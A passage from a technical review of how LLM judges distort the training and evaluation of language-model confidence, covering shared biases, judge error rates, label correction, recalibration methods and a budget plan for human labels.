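| Measure B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The two measures are equally good, and each judge is right nine times out of ten, but each judge makes one measure look perfect and the other mediocre.

Santilli and colleagues reason that a confidence measure and a judge normally work independently, so any link between them must come from a feature of the question or answer that affects both. Training on a judge's verdicts removes that independence, because the model's confidence follows any of the judge's errors that the model can recognise. Testing the trained model with the same judge is therefore like testing Measure A with the judge who believes the misconception.

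### Length, style and other shared biases

Santilli and colleagues tested their argument on eight existing confidence measures, across four models of about 7 billion parameters, four question sets and seven automatic methods for deciding whether an answer is correct. These methods included word matching, similarity scores and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, with access to the reference answer. Changing only the correctness method changed which confidence measure ranked best.

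Much of the disagreement came from the length of the answers. One common confidence measure multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 5-word answer gets 0.59 and a 20-word answer gets 0.12, even if both say the same thing. Word matching also favours short answers. If the reference answer is "Glasgow", ROUGE-L in its usual form gives "Glasgow" a perfect score of 1, but gives a correct 13-word sentence that begins with "Glasgow" only 0.14, below the common pass mark of 0.5. Both methods give the long answer a low score, so the confidence measure seems to have predicted a mistake.

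Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as if it were a confidence measure. It competed well with the real measures when answers were graded by word matching or similarity scores, but came last when LLM judges graded them. To see which grading to trust, they had four people check each of 450 answers from one of the models. The LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with these people and were little affected by length. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges for such tests, provided that someone first checks the judge against human verdicts on the same task.

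They also warn that if the same model serves as the judge and as part of the confidence measure, the judge's errors will probably be related to the confidence and could inflate the result. They expect the effect to be limited because the judge is rarely wrong, but their judge had reference answers and graded single sentences. Judges without reference answers are wrong much more often.

In a similar case from their own comparison, they trained some probes on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts and others on word-matching labels, and found that the probes' standing changed dramatically depending on how correctness was decided. A probe may do better when the test labels come from the same source as its training labels, although other differences between the labels could also explain the change.

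Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could be a less visible shared bias when models state their confidence in words. The earlier figures for hedged answers give a rough estimate of its size. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, hedges half its answers at random, and gives the hedged answers a low confidence. This confidence is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.50. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, would accept 78% of the unhedged answers and 61% of the hedged ones, so the confidence would look informative, with a measured AUROC of 0.60.

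#### Choosing a convenient judge

Researchers can also exploit these differences, deliberately or not. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) looked for the method of judging correctness that most favoured each confidence measure. One measure, the probability of the least likely word in the answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests when several LLM judges decided correctness and in 50% when the researchers chose the most favourable method. For another measure, answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

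Their remedy is to calculate AUROC separately with several judges and prompts and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached 0.04, as large as many of the differences reported between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten helped little further. Averaging reduces the effect of which judge was picked, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. If they all mark the misconception in the ten-answer example as correct, Measure A still gets a perfect average score.

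### How rarely anyone checks the judge

Both papers appeared in 2025. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, looked at what researchers do in practice. They surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the main collection of language-processing research. LLM judges were the most common way of deciding correctness, with 39% of the papers using them. Another 28% used word overlap, 21% used exact or approximate matching, and only 9% used human labels. (Some papers used more than one method.)

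Of the 61 papers that relied on automatic verdicts, 14 (23%) compared those verdicts with human ones. The survey includes Tao and colleagues' paper on CONQORD and records no human validation for it, so nobody appears to have checked the GPT-4 verdicts on which CONQORD's large improvements in ECE depend.

Comparing verdicts is also not enough, because a judge can agree well with people and still put confidence measures in the wrong order, as both judges in the ten-answer example do. Ilia and Aziz found that checks of this ordering are even rarer than checks of the verdicts.

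Newer tests still give one model several roles. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 answers to each question and uses GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group serves as the confidence. GPT-5.4 is also one of the five models tested. If it grouped its own answers together more readily than those of other models, its measured confidence would be too high. This bias would be less serious than one in deciding which answers are true, which the method does by comparing them with references, but the reported ECE figures can't rule it out.

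### Why the best confidence measures lose most

Ilia and Aziz also ran an experiment in which two Llama models and two Qwen models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, each answered 100 trivia questions, 100 ordinary factual questions and 100 ambiguous ones. One person marked all 12 sets of answers, one set per model and question type, and a second person marked two of the sets as a check. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, first using the human verdicts and then using those of many automatic judges, from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini.

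They grouped the judges by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge accepts most of the correct answers and most of the answers it accepts are correct. The table averages their results over the 12 combinations, or 11 for the middle group. With human verdicts, the best measure in each combination averaged an AUROC of 0.78, and the worst averaged 0.58.

| Judge's F1 | Change in AUROC, best measure | Change in AUROC, worst measure | Average rank, best measure (truly 1st) | Average rank, worst measure (truly 7th) |
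|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.04 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| below 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.12 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Using judges to grade answers distorts the results most for the most informative measures. With the weakest judges, the best and worst measures end up with almost the same average rank, close to the 4 that random ordering would give. Good judges distort the ranking much less on average, though not in every case. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 when people graded the answers and 0.81 when the good judges did, and it fell from first place to between second and third.

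Some of this loss is harmless. By the formula derived from Santilli and colleagues, unrelated errors shrink every measure's lead over chance by the same factor, so the measure with the largest lead loses the most. With only 100 answers, a measure can also come first among seven partly by luck, and it would then drop a little under any other set of labels. But shrinkage can't explain why the worst measures improved or why the order changed so much.

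#### Two kinds of judge error

Ilia and Aziz explain the rest by separating false acceptances from false rejections and looking at the confidence attached to each. Suppose a system uses an answer only if its confidence is above 50%. A judge's error can then help or hurt the confidence measure.

| Judge's error | Confidence above 50% | Confidence below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong answer | undeserved credit | undeserved penalty |
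| Rejects a correct answer | undeserved penalty | undeserved credit |

An informative measure gives low confidence to most wrong answers and high confidence to most correct ones, so most of the judge's errors land in the two penalty cells. If a measure is no better than chance, the errors can fall evenly across the cells and largely cancel out.

As a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to predict the judge's errors, those errors start to raise its score instead of lowering it on a test graded by the same judge. The test would therefore underrate a model whose confidence followed the truth and overrate one whose confidence followed the judge.

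The same table shows why a judge's overall quality predicts the distortion only roughly. F1 depends on the number of errors, not on the confidence attached to them. Both judges in the ten-answer example have an F1 of 0.91, but they favour opposite measures. In the experiment, even judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed considerably in how closely their ranking of the seven measures matched the human one.

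One of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, also wrote some of the answers. Ilia and Aziz read their plots as showing that, when it judged its own answers to trivia questions, the wrong answers it accepted tended to be ones it had given high probability when writing them. One would expect this pattern if the judge and the answering model share mistakes, and it gives the confidence measure undeserved credit. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few wrong verdicts among 100 answers.

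### What a sound test reports

The two papers' results are compatible, though Santilli and colleagues recommend LLM judges and Ilia and Aziz warn against adopting them carelessly. LLM judges were among the best automatic options in both studies, and both papers ask for human validation. Ilia and Aziz set a stricter standard for that validation. They argue that agreement between the judge and people is not enough, and that a good result for one task, answering model or confidence measure doesn't carry over to another. I think the stricter standard is right for trained confidence, because it is trained to match the judge's verdicts, including the errors, and ordinary confidence measures are not.

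The most important thing to report is therefore a comparison of the trained confidence with human-checked labels, on answers not used in training. This comparison doesn't use the judge, and it needn't be large. If a model gives 90% confidence to a group of answers, checking 100 of them will usually estimate the share that are correct to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect an error of 10 or 20 points. Ilia and Aziz likewise found that 100 answers per combination were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends drawing such samples at random across the full range of difficulty. A sample of easy questions would contain few of the mistakes that matter.

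A judge that took no part in the training can then mark a much larger set of answers. If the ECE is clearly higher with its verdicts than with the training judge's, the model may have learned the training judge's errors along with its confidence. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because they may be equally lenient or accept the same false claims. The second judge should preferably have reference answers, even if the training judge had none.

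A sound test also reports the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately for each level of the model's confidence. An overall false-acceptance rate can hide a misconception that the judge and the model share, which would show up as a high rate among the model's confident wrong answers. This breakdown also shows whether a corrected ECE can be trusted, since the correction by Hanada and Futami assumes that the judge's error rates don't change with the model's confidence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary with the input or its difficulty as a problem for future work.

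The breakdown requires more human labels than the direct comparison. If 95% of a model's most confident answers are correct, people have to check about 2,000 of them to find 100 wrong ones, and the estimated false-acceptance rate could still be off by up to 10 points. A developer with a small budget should first compare the confidence with human labels, then measure the judge's error rates only at the confidence levels where the two differ widely.

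Human labels contain errors too. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes, error rates measured against a person's labels show how well the judge agrees with that person, not whether it is correct. The difference can be large when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a person mislabels 5% of each kind, marking four correct answers wrong and one wrong answer correct. A perfect judge would accept four of the 23 answers the person marked wrong, so it would seem to have a false-acceptance rate of 17%. A second person could find these labeling errors by checking only the five answers where the judge and the first person disagree, but would miss any mistake that the judge and the first person share.

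## Which remedies work, and where do they stop?

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, simple arithmetic can undo the average effect of its errors. An ideal learner reports the judge's acceptance rate, *a* + (*b* − *a*)*m*. Solving for the true probability *m* gives

*m* = (acceptance rate − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

For the judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (*a*) and 90% of correct ones (*b*), an acceptance rate of 60% gives the true probability, (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

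### Correcting the labels

The formula also works on single verdicts. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the corrected label is (verdict − *a*) / (*b* − *a*), which for this judge is 1.17 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection. Neither number is a possible probability, but over many answers the labels average to the right one. If 100 answers each have an even chance of being correct, the judge accepts about 60, and 60 labels of 1.17 and 40 of −0.5 average 0.5.

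Hanada and Futami use such labels with the logarithmic penalty to adjust the confidence of a finished model. Training a large model this way is riskier. For an accepted answer with reported confidence *q*, the penalty is −1.17 log *q* + 0.17 log(1 − *q*), which falls without limit as *q* approaches 1. A model that can memorise individual answers could keep lowering its penalty by reporting confidence ever closer to 1. Hanada and Futami prevent this by fitting only simple curves and keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The squared penalty is safer because it cannot fall without limit.

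#### Corrected accuracy

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the formula to a model's overall accuracy. Epidemiologists have used the same correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. People label a sample of answers to estimate *a* and *b*, and the confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations with the 30%/90% judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the paper's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never did.

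The correction needs many labels, however. By the paper's formula, 200 labels split evenly between correct and wrong answers would estimate the example's accuracy at 50%, plus or minus 9 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If people marked 200 random answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be 7 points.

The paper calculates how accurate a judge must be to beat human marking alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time when half the answers are correct, which is the most favourable case, and about 93% of the time when 90% of them are correct.

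#### Corrected calibration

Hanada and Futami's corrected ECE compares the average confidence in each group with the average corrected label, instead of with the share of answers the judge accepts. In the earlier example, the distorted model had a perfect ECE of 0 when measured against the judge's verdicts, but its corrected ECE would be 0.17, the true value.

The researchers also tested corrected labels for recalibrating classifiers trained on four public sets of income, credit, mortgage and medical-expenditure records. Two to four simulated annotators labelled each case and made errors at fixed rates. To recalibrate, the researchers divided the confidence scale into ranges and replaced each confidence with the average label in its range. The table shows ECE against the original labels, averaged over the classifiers.

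| Data set | Before | Recalibrated on raw labels | Recalibrated on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

On three of the four sets, recalibrating on the raw labels was worse than not recalibrating. Recalibrating on corrected labels helped on all four, though not with every type of curve. For example, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the ECE on MEPS to 0.121.

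This is a best case, because the simulated annotators had constant error rates. A harder test used photographs that three people had each labelled, with errors that may depend on the picture. The correction still lowered the ECE against the reference labels, while recalibrating on the raw labels raised it. None of these experiments used an LLM judge.

#### When one pair of error rates isn't enough

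The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between kinds of answer. In the earlier example of 100 answers, ten of which repeat a misconception that the judge shares, *a* averages 0.2 and *b* averages 1.

| Answers | Share correct | Share the judge accepts | Corrected with average rates | Corrected with each group's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 misconceptions | 0% | 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
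| The other 90 | 78% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| All 100 | 70% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| **ECE** | | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0 |

With the average rates, the correction gets the overall accuracy exactly right but makes the calibration worse. It removes too little from the misconceptions and too much from everything else. A developer who checked only the corrected accuracy would think the correction had worked.

Separate rates for each group solve the problem, but someone has to recognise the group and label enough answers in it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests doing this for visible features such as length. If the judge accepts everything in a group, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so its verdicts there contain no information. The correction is also unreliable when the judge is only slightly better than chance. If *b* − *a* is 0.1, it multiplies any error in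 the measured acceptance rate by ten.

The judge's error rates can also differ between answering models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a *b* − *a* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

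Giving each model its own error rates removed the false certainty but produced an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's *b* − *a* did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

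If training changes a model's answers, error rates measured before training may no longer apply, so a developer should measure them again.

### Calibrating the judge first

When a judge gives probabilities, a developer can correct those before using them as confidence targets. Platt scaling turns the judge's probability *r* into

σ(*k* · log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) + *c*),

where *k* stretches or shrinks the probabilities and *c* shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with *c* fixed at 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted *k* = 1.04 and *c* = −0.56 for their judge, which turns a probability of 80% into 71% and one of 50% into 36%.

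Their study gives the best evidence of how a calibrated judge behaves while another model trains on its probabilities. They built the judge themselves and made only one training run per condition, so the result needs independent confirmation. On answers written during training, the judge's ECE was about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model. Their judge was slightly too cautious, with an average probability 4 to 6 points below the share of correct answers, compared with 9 to 13 points for the ordinary judge. This gap would be expected to close or reverse if the answering model had learned to exploit the judge, but it did neither over the 100 training steps.

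In the separate run on hard problems, the judge was overconfident instead. Its scores still separated correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89, but the correction was off because Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted it to answers of mixed difficulty. They propose refitting it on about a hundred hard answers but haven't tested that.

#### Recalibration on a new subject

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the correction fitted on mathematics to other subjects. The table shows each judge's ECE before and after the correction.

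| Subject | Their judge, before | Their judge, after | Ordinary judge, before | Ordinary judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exam questions | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction improved both judges on mathematics, but on every other subject it helped their judge and harmed the ordinary one. A developer with labels only for mathematics couldn't have predicted this difference. Refitting the correction on 100 programming labels lowered their judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on programming from 0.142 to 0.090.

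Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such transfers more broadly, with 13 judges, eight tasks and 1,176 combinations. Platt scaling fitted on a different task had a harm rate, a measure of how often recalibration backfires, of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Part of this difference may come from the method, since temperature scaling fits only one number and can go wrong in fewer ways. Each test used only 24 answers, so single results are noisy, but the advantage of using labels from the new task agrees with what Agnihotri and Kapoor found.

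Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in the answering model's accuracy between the two tasks is a poor predictor of calibration failure. The correlation was 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another, and the first figure was not clearly different from zero. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled answers alone, because two tasks can look identical until someone checks which answers are correct.

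#### What a curve can't separate

Platt scaling and temperature scaling give the same corrected probability to all answers that the judge scored equally. Suppose a judge gives 95% to 100 answers. Ninety are ordinary answers, of which 95% are correct, and the other ten repeat a misconception and are wrong. About 86 of the 100 are correct, so perfect recalibration changes 95% to 86%. The judge is then calibrated on average, but the model is still trained to be 86% confident in the misconceptions, and its target for the ordinary answers is now too low.

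A correction that uses more information might separate the two groups. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used 4,000 labelled pairs to train linear probes that predict from a judge's internal activity whether its choice between two responses was right. With Llama 70B as the judge, the probe had an ECE of 0.025 on new pairs testing correctness, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On JudgeBench, which the probe had not been trained on, the figures were 0.077 and 0.145.

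On RewardBench, an easier set, the probe did worse than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.067 against 0.045. The judge was right 89% of the time there, so its usual high confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The probes were also weak at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROCs on JudgeBench ranging from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, including 0.58 for Llama 70B. They mostly corrected the general level of confidence, which a simple curve can also do, and there is little sign that they would detect a blind spot. They also require access to the judge's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models.

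A more ambitious option is to train the judge itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small judges to predict how a population would divide between two responses. They compared two ways to use 50,000 labels: ten on each of 5,000 pairs, or one on each of 50,000 pairs. Using one label per pair, with reinforcement learning and a Brier reward, worked better, probably because the judge saw ten times as many pairs. However, the two options also used different training methods, which may explain some of the difference.

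The trained Qwen-2.5-7B judge had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling. For Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE (0.083 versus 0.088), but the trained judge had a clearly lower Brier score. Using 50,000 labels for calibration alone is hard to justify when temperature scaling, which fits a single number, does about as well.

These labels also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which voted while playing randomly chosen personas. The judges therefore learned Gemini's distribution of preferences, not whether answers are correct, and the ECE figures measure agreement with Gemini. If such a judge were used to train another model's confidence, that model would still be learning Gemini's uncertainty, through the judge.

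The methods need very different numbers of labels.

| Method | Labels used | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 | mostly answer keys and programs |
| Platt scaling | 1,024, or 100 to refit on a new subject | answer keys |
| Linear probe | 4,000 | half answer keys, half human preferences |
| Training the judge on votes | 50,000 | another language model |

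People would have to supply these labels for questions without an answer key. Only temperature scaling and Platt scaling can work with a few hundred labels.

### Using several judges

Combining judges works well when their mistakes are unrelated. If three such judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, a majority vote accepts about 10%, and a unanimous vote accepts less than 1%.

Now suppose that one wrong answer in ten repeats a misconception that all three judges accept. Each judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, so it accepts about 11% of the others. The majority vote now accepts 13% of wrong answers, which is still lower than a single judge's 20%, but it accepts every misconception. All three judges accept about 10% of wrong answers, instead of under 1%, and almost 99% of those are misconceptions. A developer who treated unanimity as proof would give these answers the highest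 confidence targets.

Shared mistakes also undermine attempts to estimate the judges' error rates without true labels. Hanada and Futami estimated their annotators' error rates this way. With three or more annotators, the pattern of agreement determines each one's error rates, provided that their errors are independent given the true label and that one knows whether their labels tend to be right or reversed. The method is attractive for LLM judges because their verdicts cost little. But if three judges always gave the same verdict, including when they shared a misconception, the method would estimate all their error rates as zero.

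#### The case for keeping weak judges

Developers usually keep only the most accurate judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* argues that this is a mistake when the aim is a good probability and some labels are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time.

The paper's method gives each judge a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy, and adds up the weights of the votes. Suppose responses A and B start out equally likely to be better, and a judge with 90% accuracy prefers A. The probability that A is better is now 90%. If a second judge with 30% accuracy also prefers A, the probability falls to 79%, and if it prefers B, the probability rises to 95%. Discarding the weak judge would leave it at 90% either way.

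The paper tested this on four sets of paired responses, with between 38 and 174 judges per set. It used the labels for half of the pairs to fit the weights and a final calibration curve. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the logarithmic penalty on all four sets, by 19% to 123%. On JudgeBench, where fitting used 175 labelled pairs, the penalty rose from 0.016 with all 38 judges to 0.019 with five.

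These penalties are surprisingly low. A panel would get a penalty of 0.016 by giving the correct response a probability of 98.4% every time, yet the best of the 14 judges Tian and colleagues tested on JudgeBench was right only 77% of the time. Pooling could produce such a large gain only if the judges' mistakes were mostly unrelated, and the studies of shared errors suggest otherwise. Until someone reproduces the figures, the theoretical argument is the better reason to keep weak judges.

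That argument is sound within limits. Anyone who knows how reliable each judge is can ignore extra verdicts, so adding them can't raise the lowest achievable penalty. But the paper's proofs assume that the judges err independently for a given correct answer, and the weights rely on the same assumption.

Suppose three judges with 90% accuracy accept a misconception, and a fourth, with 60% accuracy, rejects it. Dropping the fourth judge for low accuracy would lose the most useful vote in the panel, but keeping it barely helps, because these weights still give the misconception a probability of 99.8%. The method would need to learn to treat this pattern of votes as a warning. The paper allows a further adjustment for features such as topic or the level of agreement between judges, which could do this if people had labelled enough cases of the pattern.

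A judge is worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the other judges, even if it makes more of them. Choosing judges by accuracy alone can make their mistakes less varied, since more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. If every available judge accepts the same misconception, no way of combining their verdicts will fix it, so the correction has to come from a reference answer, a reliable document or a person.

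### What to do with a few hundred human labels

Suppose a team can afford 400 human labels and its model is right about 70% of the time. I would spend half of them before training and half afterwards, in this order:

1. Improve the verdicts before spending any labels. Give the judge reference answers wherever they exist, and remove hedges and stated confidence from the answers it sees. This reduces errors that later corrections can't, including misconceptions that the judge and the model share.

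2. Draw 200 of the model's own answers at random and have people mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts. About 60 will be wrong and 140 correct. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, the estimates will be accurate to within about 10 and 5 percentage points. This is enough to learn whether the judge is lenient or strict, and whether it is so close to chance that the team needs a different one.

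3. Read every wrong answer that the judge accepted, which will be about 12 answers. If several have the same topic, misconception or turn of phrase, the judge may have a blind spot there. The team can leave such answers out of the training data or have people label more of them. This protects the ranking of the answers, which a calibration curve can't repair. It will miss rare problems, since a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the total will appear only about twice in the sample.

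4. Correct the confidence targets with the same 200 labels. If the judge gives probabilities, fit temperature or Platt scaling to them. If it gives only verdicts, use the measured error rates. Doing both would correct the same error twice. This brings the targets to roughly the right level on average.

5. After training, have people mark 100 new answers, and use them to recalibrate the trained model's own confidence. Human labels remove much of the leniency that earlier steps missed, because the judge plays no part in this one. They also account for any change in the model's answers during training.

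6. Use the last 100 labels only for testing, on answers that played no part in any earlier step. This gives the team a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge. It can estimate the model's overall accuracy to within about 9 points, which is enough to catch a large general error in the confidence. Checking the model's "90% sure" answers in particular would take a separate set of labels.

If the team has only 100 labels in total, it should skip steps 2 to 4 and divide the labels between recalibrating the trained model and testing it. Correcting the judge's targets is useful, but recalibrating the trained model corrects much of the same error with fewer labels.
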